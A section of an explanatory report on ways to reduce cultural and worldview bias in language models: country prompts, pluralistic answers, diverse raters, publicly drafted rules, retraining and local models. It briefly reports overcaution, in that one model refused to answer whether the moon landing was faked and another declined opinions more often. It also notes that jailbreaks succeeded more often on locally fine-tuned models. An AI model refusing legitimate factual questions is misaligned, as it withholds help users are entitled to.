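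The last item on the list is therefore the most useful for prediction and the easiest to provide. A developer could publish its model's answers to a few hundred territorial questions in several languages without revealing any trade secrets. Information about training is more useful for explaining an answer than for predicting it. American agencies can ask for some of both under M-26-04, but that doesn't make the information public.

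### Naming a culture in the prompt

The easiest countermeasure is to tell the model whose culture to follow. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested this on five versions of OpenAI's GPT. They had each model answer the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, first as "an average human being" and then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. They repeated most of the tests with ten different wordings.

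Naming the country in the prompt cut the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the survey results from 2.42 to 1.57, and brought the answers closer to them for 71% of the countries. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But it rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan. GPT-4o's ordinary answers already resembled those of Finns, so naming Finland had little to correct and seems to have produced a caricature. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes this study differently.

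 That 2026 paper reports that the models kept their Western values whatever culture the prompt named, which the result for Jordan contradicts.

Naming a country seems to work better with newer models. Daryani and colleagues found that it cut the distance by well over half in four current models, compared with about a third for GPT-4o here. However, the two studies used different countries and prompts.

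Wedgwood and colleagues found that the wording of the instruction matters a great deal. They told models that the user came from a particular country, told them to answer as someone from that country, or asked them to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer each wording brought the answers to the survey results, averaged over 13 combinations of country and language. The models' answers started at a distance of 0.31 to 0.37 from the survey results.

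| Model | "I am from Egypt" | "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Mentioning the user's country is the wording closest to ordinary use, and it helped least. It removed only about 2% of GPT-5.4's distance, while asking for a prediction removed about a fifth. An Egyptian who wants help with a letter might mention Egypt but probably won't ask the model to predict Egyptian opinion.

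The gains also came mostly from a few subjects. Models were good at making answers more religious for Arab countries, but poor at predicting trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated trust in India and failed to predict the high level of trust in China. This suggests that the models, like stereotypes, capture the most familiar contrasts between countries but little of the detail. For Britain, Canada and the United States, asking Qwen for a prediction moved its answers further from the survey results.

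*The American Ghost in the Machine* reports similar failures. Naming a country reduced the total distance for seven of eight models but increased Llama 3.1's by 27%. When the researchers named France, all eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France. In the best result, DeepSeek V3.1's total distance fell from 1,037 to 792. This is a 24% reduction, but the paper reports 31% because it divides by the final figure.

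*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which naming a nationality in the prompt improved the match with real participants, but changing only the prompt language didn't reliably do so. Language can still change the advice a model gives. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models prompted in English rated the same signs of depression as more severe than when prompted in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend that a friend see a therapist. Matching local attitudes more closely could therefore make someone who needs treatment less likely to hear about it.

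### Asking for several perspectives

A user or developer can instead ask a model for several views and let the reader choose. This avoids having to guess the reader's culture, but it can create false balance. Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 68.8% of them with several viewpoints. Giving several viewpoints may be appropriate for the Declaration's right to paid holidays, but hardly for its right not to be enslaved.

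*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how much variety a simple request can add to a model's answers. The researchers, mostly at Meta, used everyday prompts such as requests for travel tips and writing help. When they asked the same model four separate times, at least one answer expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed "survival" values, which put security first, 30% of the time. When they told the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", those figures rose to 60% and 53%.

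The models could therefore write from these perspectives but rarely did so by default. The request still leaves the definition of diverse to the model, and a model that writes mostly from a secular outlook may produce a traditional answer that few traditional people would recognise. Four answers also take longer to read than one, which is a drawback for someone who only wants to know what to write in a sympathy card.

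### Raters from many countries

If a company's raters all come from similar backgrounds, hiring a wider range of people seems an obvious improvement. The best-known attempt to do this is PRISM, a public dataset of ratings from 1,500 people. Zhang and colleagues have since released a larger one called Community Alignment.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
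| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Countries with groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | US and UK | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Typical number of comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |

Using varied raters does little to counter the slant if all the answers they see are alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One rater would prefer a reply that mentions faith and another a secular one. If the model only offers secular replies, both raters must pick one, and the developer doesn't learn that they disagree.

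To find out how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person chose among four answers to everyday prompts. Three came from a set written to represent two opposing values and a balance between them, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama. People in every country varied widely in the values they preferred, but nearly all of the 21 models tested in English leaned towards secular and self-expression values. The models' range covered only 41% of people's scores.

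That figure probably overstates the mismatch, because the main analysis leaves out every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama answer. People who were happy with a typical chatbot reply therefore counted for less. The overall pattern is still believable because the models' answers varied so little.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Llama models to favour one of four values: secular, traditional, self-expression or survival. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers for training, according to the value it was told to favour. A judge model then compared the fine-tuned models with the original models. Those trained on PRISM's original answers did little better than chance, while those trained on answers deliberately written to differ from one another won roughly 70–90% of the comparisons. The experiment shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but it did not test whether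 Brazilian raters would produce a model that Brazilians like better.

Community Alignment uses deliberately varied answers too, and Meta paid its raters between $28 and $90 an hour, which few small developers could afford at this scale. A developer must also decide how to use the disagreement it records. If it trains one assistant on everyone's ratings in the usual way, the majority's preference can override the others, whichever countries the raters come from.

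### Rules drafted with the public

Developers can also ask the public to help write the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then trained one model on the public's rules and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's rules at the time.

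They didn't simply choose the most popular proposals. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each proposal, the researchers calculated

consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B,

and they kept proposals that scored at least about 0.72. Suppose that 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support a rule. Around 83% of all participants agree with it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, so it fails. If both groups agree equally, each needs about 85% support.

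*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that such a process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this because the larger group can't outvote the smaller one, but a minority too small to form its own group isn't protected. The method also tends to drop anything contentious. The remaining rules, such as being honest, friendly and objective, are ones few people object to, but they don't determine what a model should write about an issue like abortion.

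The results fit that pattern. The model with the public's rules showed less social bias than the model with Anthropic's rules on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability and age, and did about as well on maths and general knowledge. The two models didn't measurably differ in how close they were to conservatives relative to liberals. The model with the public's rules was two to three percentage points less like every political group, probably because it declined to give opinions more often. It could give fuller answers to factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's rules refused to answer.

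OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. A model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec agreed with them about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which include some of the subjects where slant matters most.

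About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English. OpenAI adopted some of the changes they seemed to want and rejected or postponed others, without checking the final wording with them. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that in earlier trials, some outside teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access. Public input can show a company which of its rules are unpopular, but OpenAI still decided which complaints to act on.

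### Retraining an open model

Anyone with enough computing power can change an open model directly. The American company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek-R1 to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship while keeping the model's reasoning ability, according to its *R1 1776*. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* explains that human experts identified around 300 topics, and the company fine-tuned the model on selected questions and answers.

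Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using people and judge models to assess how often it evaded a question or gave a sanitised answer. The company describes the model as fully "uncensored". Its performance on general benchmarks, including mathematics, didn't get worse overall.

These tests measure evasion, which is only part of worldview bias. A model could answer every question about Taiwan and still present only one side. Perplexity's test of evasion therefore can't establish that R1 1776 is "unbiased", as the company calls it. To check whether retraining replaced one slant with another, outside researchers would need to compare both models' answers on subjects beyond the 300 topics, including disputes in which American and Chinese interests are reversed.

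### Adding text from under-represented places

Retraining a model on a few hundred topics can't make up for a culture missing from its training data, so some developers add much more text from a particular country, though little may be available. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, which found that creators in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the total.

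The text available in a language may have its own slant. A developer who adds every page in Turkmen to the training data would probably add a lot of government news, because Turkmenistan has so little press freedom. Repeating the few independent pages many times would give them more weight, but it would also teach the model the opinions of a handful of writers.

Two small models trained further on local text scored slightly lower than the original model on multiple-choice questions about local society, history and language. Typhoon, from the Thai company SCBX, and Nordic-Llama, from the research centre AI Sweden, both started from Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. Typhoon got 45.8% right in Thai, compared with 47.1% for the original Llama. Nordic-Llama got 61.4%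 right in Norwegian, compared with 62.4%.

The extra training therefore didn't measurably improve local knowledge, and it seems to have done harm elsewhere. Nordic-Llama's score on the English questions fell from 97% to 83%. Attempts to bypass safety training also succeeded two to three times as often on both models as on Llama. Nordic-Llama may have done better on Swedish questions, which the study didn't include, and Llama's post-training may explain some of its advantage. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that training on local text makes a model more suitable.

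### Locally built models

Depending less on foreign companies is another reason for governments to support local models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) argues for them on cultural grounds, since a local developer can build in knowledge of religious beliefs, taboos, food and customs, and use the country's own laws where a foreign model might assume American ones. The guide also suggests that buying a model may be enough when the big companies already support the language well, and that connecting a commercial model to a controlled set of local documents is sometimes safer.

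Chae and colleagues tested whether local models answer questions about their own countries more accurately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the best local model in each language and for two American models.

| Language | Best local model | Score | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 81.7 | 45.9 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 98.1 | 81.9 |
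| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | 87.6 | 37.9 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama | 61.4 | 95.1 | 62.4 |
| Thai | Typhoon | 45.8 | 72.7 | 47.1 |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o. Size explains some of this, since Typhoon and Nordic-Llama are small, but HyperClovaX is one of the larger models in the study and was still well behind GPT-4o in Korean. Native speakers also rated how well longer answers suited their culture, and GPT-4o usually did at least as well as the local models. HyperClovaX scored 4.7 out of 5 for continuing a Korean novel, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4o, but there were only 15 raters across all six languages, so that gap could easily be due to chance.

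A model can know a country's customs without sharing its outlook. It can identify the main holidays of Korea's Joseon dynasty, as one question required, and still give American answers about family duty. The questions came partly from citizenship tests and civil service exams, so they also favour the state's account of what people should know. All the native speakers had university degrees, which leaves out most of the population in several of these countries.

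Other tests do find a different outlook in some local models. On the map that Buyl and colleagues drew from biographies, Teuken was near the progressive end and Jais was at the conservative end. But VentureBeat's *Large language models exhibit significant Western cultural bias, study finds* reproduces an example, from the study of Arabic text, of Jais completing Arabic sentences with Western defaults. The same model can apparently describe politicians from a conservative viewpoint and still fill in Western details about daily life.

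The developer's country may also matter less than how the developer trains its models. *Faithful or evasive?* cites a study in which Chinese and American models grouped more by how their developers had trained them to behave than by nationality. A local company that fine-tunes Llama on answers written by GPT could easily end up with a model whose outlook is mostly American.

Even a model with a clearly local outlook has to take that outlook from particular people. Jais serves Arabic speakers from Morocco to Oman, who disagree about religion and government as much as Europeans do. SEA-LION, a Singaporean project, aims to represent Southeast Asia, which includes mostly Muslim Indonesia, the mostly Catholic Philippines and communist-run Vietnam. Chae and colleagues mention SEA-LION's claim to regional cultural knowledge but didn't test the model.

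Age can divide a country as much as religion does. *Buy versus Build an LLM* notes that traditions are fading in some countries as younger people adopt global norms. A government that builds a model to protect those traditions would favour older citizens over younger ones, and it could present the result as the national culture. State funding can also give officials a say in how the model describes the government itself.

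Apertus, an open model from two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre, would make a good test of whose outlook a local model reflects. Switzerland publishes its referendum results by municipality, so researchers could use Barmettler's method to see whether Apertus's answers are closer to the votes of Zurich, Geneva or a mountain village. They would need referendums held after the model's training ended, because otherwise it might have learned the results in training.
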